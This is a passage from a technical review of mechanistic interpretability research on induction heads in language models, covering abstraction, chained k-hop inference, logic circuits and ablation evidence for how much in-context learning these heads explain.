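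They also patched concept heads between translation prompts. When they took the heads' outputs from a prompt translating "child" from Spanish into Italian and put them into one translating a different word from Japanese into Chinese, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Patching the heads that produce function vectors changed the output language but kept the word.

Concept induction uses a different abstraction from the one in the ABA task. A concept induction head ignores spelling and language, but it still copies a particular meaning. It can't get from "iac ilege iac" to "ks", because they share no meaning. Heads that produce function vectors are better candidates for representing abstract roles, since they carry the task while other heads carry the content. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1 70B, the function vector heads are largely the same as the symbolic induction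 heads.

There is some evidence that the abstract heads develop from the simple ones. In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept induction heads had high scores for copying single tokens earlier in training. Yang and colleagues cite a similar finding for heads that produce function vectors. In another model, Pythia-6.9b, ablating token induction heads also harmed translation. Feucht and colleagues think the two types of head may be partly fused in Pythia because it had much less training.

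### Graph walks and misleading geometry

The opposite mistake is to credit a model with abstraction when it is only copying. In 2025, Park and colleagues placed 16 unrelated words on a four-by-four grid and gave language models a long random walk across it, with sequences such as "apple bird milk sand" in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. After about a thousand words, Llama-3.1-8B gave about 90 percent of its probability to valid next words. When the researchers averaged the model's internal vectors for each word and plotted them in two dimensions, the grid appeared in the plot. They described this as "an emergent re-organization of representations that allows the model to perform well".

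*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, published in 2026, gives a simpler explanation. If "bird" has followed "apple" before, the two must be neighbours, so an induction head that promotes "bird" after "apple" always makes a valid move. After a long walk, most words have been followed by all their neighbours, so the head can divide its attention among them without needing a map.

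Ablation supports this explanation:

| Heads ablated | Probability given to valid words |
|---|---|
| None | About 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | About 0.85 |
| Top 4 induction heads | About 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | About 0.40 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | About 0.30 |

Removing 32 induction heads left the grid in place but cut accuracy by more than half. The model could therefore have the grid without being able to do the task well. Removing the previous-token heads damaged both the grid and accuracy. Alone, that result would have seemed to confirm that the model uses the grid.

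A previous-token head adds information about the preceding word to the current word's vector. In a random walk, the preceding word is always a neighbour, so each word's vector, averaged over many occurrences, contains some of each neighbour's vector. The 2026 analysis tested whether this could produce the grid by giving 16 words random vectors, which showed no pattern, and adding to each the average of its neighbours' vectors. A grid appeared after this single step.

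If the original vectors all have length 1 and are at right angles, the cosine similarity between any two is 0. Mixing adds a quarter of each neighbour's vector to a word's own. For two adjacent words in the middle of the grid, where each word has four neighbours, the dot product is then ¼ + ¼, or 0.5. Each vector's squared length is 1 + 4 × (¼)², or 1.25, so the cosine similarity is 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.4. Two middle words that are diagonal to each other share two neighbours, and their similarity is 0.1. Words in opposite corners share none, and their similarity stays at 0. Mixing therefore gives words that are close on the grid more similar vectors, although no component has represented the grid as a whole.

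The ablations don't justify the claim in the analysis's abstract that induction circuits can "fully" explain performance. Without its 32 best induction heads, the model still gave valid steps a probability well above the roughly 0.2 expected from choosing at random among the 16 words, and it still improved as the walk got longer. The mixing model also doesn't explain why the grid becomes visible only late in the text, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

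In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether models can use the grid. They call a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the model's response, and inert if researchers can read it from the model's vectors but the model doesn't use it. Several open-weight models predicted valid steps well when they continued a walk directly. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to name the next word in a separate reply, although their vectors encoded the grid about equally well in both cases. Literal induction would account for this difference. When the model continues the walk, an induction head can usually match the current token, because it is the last word of the walk and has usually occurred before. In a separate reply, the head has nothing to match because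 the current token is a marker that never appeared in the walk.

In a harder test, the models saw a walk followed by examples that paired each word with the word two steps below it, and had to apply this rule to a new word. Their accuracy was about 40 percent on the four-by-four grid. When Lepori and colleagues stated each word's coordinates instead of showing a walk, some models exceeded 75 percent, so the models' main difficulty was using the grid they had encoded. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, sometimes succeeded, but not reliably.

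If copying could produce both correct answers and a map-like arrangement of vectors, neither is good evidence of abstraction. Li and Webb's networks also show that two solutions can be equally accurate on ordinary test prompts and differ only when researchers change the data or edit the vectors. The evidence for roles in the ABA task is better because literal copying gives the wrong answer there and patching a role changes the model's answer in the predicted way, sometimes even between prompts with no tokens in common.

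### The simple head and its relatives

The evidence that language models use abstract roles doesn't show that an ordinary induction head reasons. The heads that handle roles are mostly different ones, and they seem to match items by their position within an example. GPT-2 has ordinary induction heads but can't do the task, and an MLP can learn a version of it without any attention heads. Even if symbolic heads sometimes develop from ordinary ones, that wouldn't make the ordinary ones abstract. The graph-walk experiments also suggest that literal induction explains some results that had looked like abstraction.

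The three-stage circuit strengthens Murfet's case for computations resembling reasoning, because it applies a rule from some items to others that have never appeared in the pattern. But this circuit is now the best example of such a computation, and the argument for the simple head still depends on whether applying one literal rule to any token counts as inference.

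## Whether induction steps can be chained into longer inferences

An induction head takes one step, from an earlier pair of tokens to a prediction. Many people would call a process reasoning only if the result of one step is used in the next. Someone who learns that Ana is Ben's mother and that Ben is Carla's father can work out that Ana is Carla's grandmother, which neither fact implies on its own.

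A transformer might be able to chain induction steps in principle without learning to do so. Small models might learn it when researchers train them only on that task. Large language models learn from ordinary text and might solve similar problems in another way.

### The k-hop task

Sanford and two colleagues turned the idea into a task called k-hop induction. In Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, one hop goes from a token to its most recent earlier occurrence, and then to the token right after that. The next hop starts from the position where the last one ended. Formally, if X(i) is the token at position i, a single hop from i leads to

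find(i) = the largest j ≤ i for which X(j − 1) = X(i)

A model solves the task by applying this function k times and giving the token at the final position. Their example is the string "baebcabebdea":

| Hop | Starts from | Latest earlier occurrence | Ends at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, position 12 | Position 6 | b, position 7 |
| 2 | b, position 7 | Position 4 | c, position 5 |
| 3 | c, position 5 | None | Undefined |

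One hop from the final "a" gives "b", and two hops give "c". In this string "c" never follows "a", so a single induction step from "a" could not produce it.

Repeating induction in the ordinary way, by writing out each prediction and continuing from it, gives a different result from k-hop induction. If a model added "b" to the end of the string, the most recent earlier "b" would be at position 9, and the next prediction would be "d". In k-hop induction, the second search begins at position 7, so it can't reach the "b" at position 9.

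### Doubling the distance at each layer

The obvious way to build a transformer for this task is to let the first layer record previous tokens and then take one hop per layer, which requires k + 1 layers. Sanford and colleagues proved that far fewer are enough. With a single attention head in each layer, the number they need is

layers = ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2

where the brackets mean rounding down. A thousand hops take 11 layers instead of 1,001.

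The string "decdbcaba" shows how this works. Four hops from the final "a" lead to "b", "c", "d" and then "e". The first layer is a previous-token head. The second is an induction head that works at every position at once, and it stores the position it found as well as the letter there. Each later layer goes to the stored position and copies the position stored there:

| Position | After layer 2 (1 hop) | After layer 3 (2 hops) | After layer 4 (4 hops) |
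|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (a) | 8 (b) | 6 (c) | 2 (e) |
| 8 (b) | 6 (c) | 4 (d) | None |
| 6 (c) | 4 (d) | 2 (e) | None |
| 4 (d) | 2 (e) | None | None |

After layer 2, position 9 points to position 8, which points to position 6. Layer 3 combines these two hops, so position 9 now points to position 6. By then position 6 points to position 2, so layer 4 can combine the two double hops and make position 9 point to position 2, four hops away. If k is not a power of 2, the model also keeps a running total, so it can combine four hops and one hop to make five, for example.

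Only the second layer matches tokens the way an induction head does. The later layers follow stored positions, so a long chain in this construction takes one round of induction followed by several rounds of joining the results.

The order of the steps also differs from how a person would trace the chain. Position 6 reaches "e" before position 9 uses that result. If each hop is like an application of modus ponens, taking one hop per layer is like deriving b from a, then c from b, and so on. Doubling is more like combining the conditionals "if a, then c" and "if c, then e" into "if a, then e". In both methods, later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Someone who thinks reasoning has to follow the chain from its beginning would count only the slower, one-hop-per-layer method as reasoning.

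### Limits on depth

Sanford and colleagues also give evidence that doubling is close to the best a transformer can do. They show that the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k if a certain conjecture holds and the model isn't too wide, meaning that the number of heads times the length of the vectors grows more slowly than k.

The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture is about computers that work in rounds and exchange messages between rounds, where each computer's memory is much smaller than the whole input. According to the conjecture, the number of rounds they need to tell a single ring of N points from two separate rings of N/2 points each grows at least in proportion to log N.

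The proof uses two facts to connect this problem to transformers. The network of computers can imitate a transformer in a number of rounds proportional to the transformer's number of layers. The rings can also be written as a text in which two hops lead from each point to the next. If there are k points, k hops make k/2 steps, which lead back to the starting point if there are two rings but only halfway round if there is one. A very shallow transformer that solved k-hop induction would therefore let the computers tell one ring from two faster than the conjecture allows.

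*Fast attention mechanisms* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes the conjecture as widely believed, but the bound still depends on it. The bound also describes how depth must grow, not the exact minimum, so a model could use one or two fewer layers without violating it.

The limit for recurrent models, which read a text one token at a time and carry forward a memory of fixed size, doesn't depend on the conjecture. Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent model needs either at least k layers or a memory that grows in proportion to N/k⁶, where N is the length of the text. In "decdbcaba", the pair "de" comes first, but its importance becomes clear only at the end. A model that reads the string once has to remember every pair in case it matters later, while each extra layer can use what the previous one found to go one hop further. The result also covers Mamba, a newer design that works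 like a recurrent model when it generates text. The bound is weak for long chains, since N/k⁶ is only 1 with a million tokens and ten hops.

Several substitutes for standard attention that use less compute have similar limits, including one in which each token attends mainly to its neighbours. Liu and colleagues designed a different efficient substitute, in which each query attends only to the keys most similar to it, and proved that it can solve k-hop induction in nearly as few layers as standard attention. The ability to chain induction steps in few layers thus seems to depend on finding a match anywhere in the text, which an induction head also has to do.

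### What small models learn

These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Sanford and colleagues therefore trained transformers with two to six layers on tasks of up to 16 hops, using strings of 100 tokens made from four letters. Each extra layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could handle. Three layers were enough for 2 hops, four for 4, five for 8 and six for 16, as the formula predicts.

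The trained model's attention patterns also looked much like those in the construction. For a 16-hop problem, the construction has heads in layers 2 to 6 that attend to positions 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8 hops away. In the trained six-layer model, Sanford and colleagues found heads that attended 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops away. They call this suggestive but not conclusive. They did not ablate the heads, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the model relies on them.

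Models trained on 3,000 strings did almost as well as those that saw new strings throughout training, but models trained on 1,000 strings did poorly on most numbers of hops. Sanford and colleagues examined two of the models trained on 1,000 strings, one with four layers and one with six, and found that neither had learned to double the number of hops from layer to layer. The six-layer model still did much better on three hops, apparently by taking one hop in each of its last three layers.

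Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, used the same task as a test of reasoning. They admit that reasoning isn't well defined, and chose problems that seem to require it. They wanted to know whether such problems need many different layers or only many steps, so they trained looped transformers, which run the same layers several times with the same weights. The strings had 256 tokens and four letters, so guessing would give at least 25 percent accuracy:

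| Different layers | Times run | Accuracy, 16 hops | Accuracy, 32 hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 3 | 1 | 97.2% | 73.0% |
| 3 | 2 | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 68.8% | 59.4% |
| 2 | 3 | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 48.9% | 49.0% |
| 1 | 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% |

A single layer run six times was nearly as accurate as six different layers. Here each step's result literally feeds the next, because the model applies one learned operation repeatedly to its own output. Six rounds are too few to cover 32 hops one at a time, so the model must also have learned to cover more than one hop per round.

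We can't tell from the accuracies how the model did that. A model with three ordinary layers solved 97.2 percent of the 16-hop problems, although the doubling construction needs six layers for them. Sanford and colleagues point out that with only four letters in random order, a model rarely has to look far back, and that a wide model can partly compensate for having too few layers. Some of the success in both experiments may therefore come from shortcuts.

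A small model trained in a simpler setting also did not learn doubling. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with one head per layer on problems with two premises, such as "A is the father of B" and "B is the father of C". They reduced the premises to pairs of tokens, A B and B C, and mixed five such chains together. Given the first item of one chain, the model had to name the last.

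For roughly the first 400 training steps, the model only learned to guess among the five last items. It could tell them apart from the middle items because a middle item appears in two premises, once in second place and once in first, and the model had learned to let these two appearances cancel out. After about 800 steps, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. By then it worked like this:

1. The first layer recorded, at the second item of each pair, which item came before it.
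2. In the second layer, the final token A matched the record at B, and the head copied B to the final position.
3. In the third layer, B served as the new query. It matched the record at C, and the head copied C.

The second and third layers each take an ordinary induction step, and the second layer's result becomes the third layer's query. Guo and colleagues call this a sequential query mechanism. To test whether it caused the sudden jump, they simulated its training with only three adjustable numbers and left out everything that could produce guessing. The simulation still improved suddenly but skipped the guessing phase, as they had predicted.

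They contrast this mechanism with a "double induction head", derived from Sanford and colleagues' theory, which would need fewer layers for long chains, but both methods take three layers for two hops. The order of the premises may also matter. In k-hop induction every hop leads back towards the beginning of the text, but Guo and colleagues always placed the second premise after the first. When the model processes B in "A B", it hasn't yet read "B C", so it can't store the second hop there in advance, as the doubling construction would require. The finding is therefore good evidence that models can learn to chain induction steps one at a time, but weak evidence about which method they learn for longer chains.

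Guo and colleagues then tested Llama-2-7B on chains in ordinary English, for example about a species, its genus and its family. Adding one irrelevant chain halved the probability the model gave to the right answer, and it seemed to be guessing between the two chains. After further training on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, it could also handle prompts with four. They take this as a sign that the model had learned the sequential method, which works for any number of irrelevant chains. But they inferred this from its answers, and any other method that generalises the same way would explain those answers equally well.

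### Chains of implications

Induction heads can also carry out steps that are explicitly logical. In Maltoni and Ferrara (2026), *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, each problem lists five implications between letters and asks whether another one follows from them. In this example it does:

```
K>F, C>D, B>C, A>B, D>E | A>E
```

Maltoni and Ferrara trained a model with two layers, one attention head per layer and no MLPs. It had to write out the chain, A>B, B>C, C>D, D>E, and then a 1 for "follows" or a 0 for "doesn't follow". After training on 3,072 of the hundreds of billions of possible problems, it solved about 100 percent of 1,024 held-out problems. Only about a fifth of the training runs reached this accuracy within 250 passes through the data, so Maltoni and Ferrara analysed the successful ones.

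The model builds the chain by alternating two operations. In rule completion, which is an induction step across the ">" sign, the model has just written "A>" and must predict the letter that follows from A. The first layer copies "A" to the current position and to the "B" in the listed rule A>B, so the second layer can match the two positions and copy "B".

In rule chaining, the model has written "A>B," and needs to start the next rule. The second layer searches for "B" again, but now only among the letters on the left-hand side of the listed rules, and copies the "B" it finds. Maltoni and Ferrara call this induction-like, though the head copies the matched letter itself rather than the one after it, as in ordinary induction. The search is still needed because if no rule begins with "B", the chain has ended and the model should write a blank.

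The last step is to check whether any rule in the written chain ends with the letter on the right-hand side of the question.

On 4,096 new problems, the second-layer head gave the expected position 99.2 percent of its attention during rule completion and 99.8 percent during rule chaining. Maltoni and Ferrara did not confirm this by ablation. Attention patterns are still better evidence here than in a large model, because this model has no MLPs and no other heads in that layer that could compute the answer instead.

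Unlike a text that only contains "Lena Okafor", these problems state the conditionals that modus ponens requires, and the model uses them correctly. But the inference is valid because of the task rather than the circuit, since the same circuit would complete "A>B" whether the sign meant "is taller than" or "sits next to", and the conclusion would follow only if it meant "is taller than".

Maltoni and Ferrara use the term horizontal reasoning for when a model writes each result into the text and reads it again, so it needs to make only one short step at a time. In vertical reasoning, intermediate results pass from layer to layer before the model writes anything. Their example of vertical reasoning is a task that Brinkmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which a model reads the connections of a branching tree in random order and writes the path from the root to a given endpoint. In one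 tree, the path to node 9 is 4, 8, 2, 5, 9. Node 4 also leads to node 13, so the model can't choose 8 until it has traced the whole path back from 9.

A six-layer model trained on 150,000 trees learned to find paths through trees with 99.9 percent accuracy. At the last position of the prompt, it moves one level up the tree per layer with an induction-like match. Some paths have up to 15 steps, too many for six layers to cover this way, so the model also works out parts of the path at other positions and joins them in its last layers. How it joins them is not fully understood, though the approach resembles the doubling construction.

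The order in which the model wrote the path greatly affected how much depth the task required. The two-layer model without MLPs reached only 54 percent accuracy when it had to start from the root, but 99.7 percent after two passes through the data when it could write the same path from the endpoint up. Sanford and colleagues proved a similar result for k-hop induction, showing that a one-layer transformer of limited width has to write at least k intermediate tokens. Writing intermediate results can replace depth, as long as the model can work out each next step from the text so far.

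Depth alone didn't lead to vertical reasoning. When Maltoni and Ferrara trained a six-layer model to answer the implication problems with only 1 or 0, it memorised the training problems and did little better than chance on new ones, even when they increased the number of training problems to 150,000. In an earlier version of the experiment, a small model did learn to answer without writing any steps, but it had no induction heads. It was counting letters, which worked because problems with a broken chain always contained one extra letter. A model can therefore answer chained problems correctly without following the chain.

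### Logic circuits in larger models

The most relevant evidence on pretrained language models comes from simple problems in propositional logic, the logic of "not", "and", "or" and "implies". In *A Implies B*, Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave three models problems with two rules and three facts. In one problem, C follows from A or B, and E follows from D. The researchers told the models that A and D are true and B is false, then asked whether C is true.

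The models had to write a short proof that begins with the relevant fact, "A is true". On problems with "or", Mistral-7B was 70 percent accurate and Gemma-2-9B was 83 percent accurate. Gemma-2-27B was 86 percent accurate on problems with "or" and "and". The researchers analysed how the models chose the first word of the proof, because the models must already have found the right rule and fact by that point.

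They found four groups of heads that pass information from one to the next. Rule-locating heads attend from the C in the question to the C in the matching rule. Mover heads carry this information to the final position. Fact-processing heads then attend to the relevant fact, and decision heads attend to the letter the model should write.

The evidence for this circuit is causal. In Gemma-2-9B, Hong and colleagues let 13 heads work normally and replaced the outputs of all the others with outputs from a prompt that asked about E. The model's preference for the right first letter stayed at 94 percent of its usual strength. When they also replaced the rule-locating heads or the decision heads, the model preferred the wrong letter about as strongly as it had preferred the right one. Replacing the fact-processing heads left only 17 percent of the original preference.

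Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested more kinds of logic in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using 11 rules and four models from the Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Mistral families. In a typical problem, A is true, B is false, C is "not A or not B", and the model has to give the truth value of C at once. In the two-hop problems, the model first has to work out an intermediate value. Chen and colleagues count Hong and colleagues' problems as one-hop.

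When the researchers removed information about one part of the prompt at a time, the facts mattered most in early layers, the logical expression in middle layers and the question in late ones. The order stayed the same when the facts came after the expression. They also identified three types of head. Splitting heads attend to the commas between clauses, transmission heads gather information at the end of a clause, and fact-retrieval heads attend to the earlier words "True" and "False". In Qwen3-14B, ablating the top 64 fact-retrieval heads reduced the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while ablating 64 heads outside these groups slightly increased it. The groups were much less distinct in the Llama and Mistral families. In Llama, ablating just eight heads of any type caused most of the damage, and in Mistral, ablating heads outside the groups was also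 harmful.

Some of these heads do part of what an induction head does, but none follows the pattern exactly:

| Heads | Similar to an induction head | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating (Hong and colleagues) | Match a letter with an earlier occurrence | Attend to the match, not to the token after it |
| Mover (Hong and colleagues) | Move information forward | Do no matching of their own |
| Fact-processing (Hong and colleagues) | Select an earlier part of the text | The right choice depends on which facts are true |
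| Decision (Hong and colleagues) | Copy a letter from the prompt | Select it with the help of earlier heads |
| Fact-retrieval (Chen and colleagues) | Find the value that goes with a variable | Skip the word "is", which literally follows the variable |
| Splitting and transmission (Chen and colleagues) | None | Respond to the structure of the prompt |

The rule-locating heads differ most clearly from induction heads. In "A or B implies C", only a full stop follows C, so a literal induction head would promote the full stop. The premises come before C, so the model has to work backwards from the conclusion to find them. Fact retrieval is closer to induction, but Chen and colleagues compare it to binding, in which a model marks an item and its attribute as belonging together, wherever they are in the text.

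Matching and copying also can't evaluate "not", "and" or "or". Gemma-2-27B has heads that attend to the words "and" and "or" and affect its answer when the researchers swap these words, but that doesn't show how the model computes the result. Chen and colleagues found that MLPs matter at each stage, but didn't determine what they compute. Hong and colleagues found that MLPs had little effect, possibly because their models only had to choose a letter already in the prompt, while Chen and colleagues' models had to produce a truth value.

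Finding chained induction heads in a model with two or three layers doesn't show that a large model solves similar problems the same way. Hong and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on the problems they had given to larger models. The small models solved them almost perfectly, but differently. They began to work out an answer while processing the facts, whereas the larger models did little until they reached the question. The small models also mixed steps that the larger models kept separate.

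In large models, some heads do use the results of others, and without any one of the four groups, Gemma-2-9B lost most or all of its preference for the right letter. If reasoning requires steps that build on each other, this is stronger evidence of it than anything a single induction head does. But the model performs a series of different operations, each once, before the first word of the proof, rather than repeating one induction step. The two-hop problems come closest to repetition. Chen and colleagues show when each part of the prompt matters in these problems, and that the facts stay important in later layers when a problem is hard, but this doesn't establish that the model computes the intermediate value and then uses it. They also studied only problems that a model answered correctly in both of two versions, about 75 percent for the Qwen3 models but under 40 percent for Llama and Mistral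 when the facts came first. A more direct test would change the intermediate value inside the model and check whether the final answer changes with it.

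## How much of a language model's behaviour induction heads explain

An induction head could make a genuine inference and still matter very little in a large model. Murfet, however, took Olsson and colleagues' paper as evidence that something like reasoning emerges as language models grow. He didn't spell out how to get from the heads to that conclusion, but the argument seems to need five claims:

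1. An induction head makes a simple inference, or something close to one.
2. Heads that pass the induction test in large models work in much the same way as the circuit in small ones.
3. Those heads account for much of what large models learn from their context.
4. What they account for includes tasks that people would call reasoning.
5. The contribution of these heads grows with the size of the model.

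The first claim depends largely on what "inference" means. The others are empirical, and the evidence for them is very uneven.

### What Olsson and colleagues showed

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by comparing a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text with its average loss on the 500th. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In trained models, the loss was about 0.4 lower on the 500th token, so the model typically gave the right token e^0.4, or about 1.5, times as much probability there as on the 50th, such as 0.3 instead of 0.2.

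Most of this improvement appeared abruptly. Roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training, which is perhaps 1 or 2 percent of the way through for a large model, the difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same period. Models with a single layer, which can't form the two-head circuit, hardly improved. On the opening of the first Harry Potter novel, models were better after the jump at completing "The Dursleys", a name that had occurred before, but worse at "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

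The timing alone doesn't show that the heads caused the improvement. Olsson and colleagues point out that models might learn at that moment to combine heads in different layers, which could produce both induction heads and other useful circuits. They also had only about 15 snapshots from all of training for the large models, so the timing is weaker evidence there.

They therefore trained models with a modified architecture that mixes each key with the one before it:

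new key(j) = s × key(j) + (1 − s) × key(j − 1)

Each head learns its own value of s, between 0 and 1. If s is small, the key at "Okafor" mostly describes "Lena", and one layer is enough for induction. One-layer models with this change developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual. The experiment suggests that induction is the minimum a model needs for the jump, but a large model may also use other mechanisms.

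The strongest evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from the induction heads. Ablation also reduced it in small models with MLPs, but there the result is harder to interpret, because MLPs and attention heads may produce the improvement jointly. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models. They rated their evidence like this:

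| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" also reports signs that induction heads in large models do more than copy. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model passed the random-token test, but when given the same sentence in English, French and German, it also attended to the word in the earlier versions that came next in meaning. Another head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It gave about 65 percent of its attention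 to earlier lines of the same type. These examples make it plausible that the heads contribute to more abstract tasks, but without ablations they don't show how much the model depends on the heads.

### How much the simple explanation recovers

Redwood used causal scrubbing to test the standard account in a two-layer model without MLPs, where the account should work best. Two of the model's heads looked like induction heads. The researchers selected tokens after which induction is especially useful and fed these two heads a different text from the rest of the model. The loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They then tested how much of this 0.053 increase would disappear if the heads received only the information they use according to the standard account.

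Restricting the values to the token at each position preserved 90 percent of the heads' benefit, restricting the keys to the previous-token head's record 79 percent, and restricting the queries to the current token only 51 percent. All three restrictions together preserved 35 percent. Redwood then relaxed the account step by step:

| What the explanation lets the heads use | Benefit recovered |
|---|---|
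| Only the standard circuit | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens when matching, instead of one | 76% |
| Also the output of three first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token, treated as if they attended to the current token itself | 86% |

A looser version reached 91 percent, but it explained less because several first-layer heads were left running as normal. The percentages aren't strictly shares of an explanation, since a bad hypothesis can score below zero and some hypotheses can score above 100. Still, the gap between 35 and 86 is large.

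Most of the additions are still recognisably induction. A head that matches "Aunt Lena" instead of "Lena" uses more evidence for the same kind of prediction, so the result doesn't show that the heads have an unrelated main function. Even in a toy model, though, describing the circuit as an inference with two premises leaves out much of what makes the heads useful. The warning in *Some common confusion about induction heads* against assuming that large models use the same mechanism still applies. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, limits its causal claim to the attention-only model and describes the mechanism in larger models as more complex.

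### Ablations in larger models

Later researchers did ablate induction heads in larger models, choosing them by their scores on random tokens. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, used Llama-3-8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2. They tested few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples of a task and then a new case. In one task the model had to label four letters "Foo" if they repeated a pair, as in "Q A Q A", and "Bar" if they were random. In another, "Foo" meant a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" a piece of furniture followed by a profession. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B had these accuracies, where guessing would give 50 percent:

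| Change to the model | Repeated letters | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 99.4% |
| Top 1% of induction heads ablated | 59.7% | 96.2% |
| Top 3% of induction heads ablated | 51.5% | 69.4% |
| Top 3% only blocked from attending in the induction pattern | 58.7% | 82.2% |
| 3% of heads ablated at random, from the same layers | 79.7% | 98.3% |

The model has 1,024 heads, so 1 percent is about ten. Blocking the induction pattern left the heads in place but stopped them attending to tokens that had followed tokens similar to the current one. This did much of the damage of full ablation, so the heads seem to contribute largely through induction. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) also reports that Llama-3.1-8B effectively lost the ability to detect such patterns when more than three induction heads were missing.

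In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find the function-vector heads, they gave a model examples with shuffled answers, such as countries paired with the wrong capitals, so that the prompt no longer showed what the task was. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task. A head has a high function-vector score if this replacement helps the model give the right answer, which suggests that the head carries information about the task.

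Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. When Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2 percent of heads by each score, the two sets did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the others. But the scores are correlated. In most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads. Ablating induction heads might therefore hurt performance only because some of them also represent the task.

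To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated 1 to 20 percent of a model's heads from one group while sparing the top 2 percent of the other. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, that means ablating about 10 to 205. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads still reduced it severely. The two groups had similar effects in the smallest model, and the difference widened as models grew.

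The tasks may explain much of the conflict between the two studies. In Crosbie and Shutova's pattern tasks, the answer is one of two labels in the examples, so a head that finds a similar example can copy its label. Yin and Steinhardt mostly used tasks such as translating a word or naming an antonym, where the examples usually show what to do but don't contain the answer. Crosbie and Shutova also didn't exclude function-vector heads from the heads they disabled. Yin and Steinhardt's method has the opposite weakness, because it never counts heads that do both jobs towards induction, even if they help through induction. Their result shows that large models can do these tasks without the heads that specialise in induction, but matching and copying may still play a part.

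Yin and Steinhardt also repeated Olsson and colleagues' measurement, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Except in the smaller models, ablating induction heads reduced this difference more than ablating function-vector heads did. Olsson and colleagues were therefore right that induction heads help a model predict later text, but a good score on their measure is poor evidence that a model can learn a task from examples.

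Even copying, the task for which induction heads are best known, depends on more than the two-head circuit. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports the effects of ablating the strongest induction head and, separately, the MLP in the same layer in eight small open models. Both ablations reduced the models' ability to complete a copied sequence, and the MLP mattered as much as the head or more. In Pythia-70m, the score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the MLP.

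### Training a model with less reward for copying

Ablating induction heads in a trained model can't show whether the model needed them to learn. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training and lost them later, but found no function-vector heads that turned into induction heads. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. If so, preventing induction heads from forming should make it harder for a model to learn tasks from examples.

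Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this with a method they call HAPAX. They trained a model with a billion parameters but gave it no credit for predicting a token that induction could have supplied. If "Lena Okafor" had already appeared, for example, the second "Okafor" after "Lena" didn't count. This removed 31.7 percent of the training tokens from the loss. The rest of the training was the same as for an ordinary model:

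| Measure | Ordinary training | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at repeating random tokens, after 5,000 steps | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Heads whose prefix-matching score ever exceeded 80% | 12 of 128 | 1 of 128 |
| Average accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, with the right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

A control model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens repeated random tokens almost as well as the ordinary model, so the loss of copying didn't come from having less training signal. At the end of training, the HAPAX model was still 66 percent worse at the repetition task. But after five examples, it named the capital of a country correctly 42 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for the ordinary model. It also developed function-vector heads, which mattered for its performance.

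The last row of the table probably makes HAPAX look better than it is. One task is to label a sentence's sentiment. If there are only two labels and the right one can't appear in the examples, all five examples have the other label, so predicting that label again is reasonable. The ordinary model got only 2.7 percent of these cases right, against 36.8 percent for HAPAX. Tasks such as forming plurals are better evidence, because the answer doesn't normally appear in the prompt under either condition. HAPAX was ahead there too, by 77 to 64 percent.

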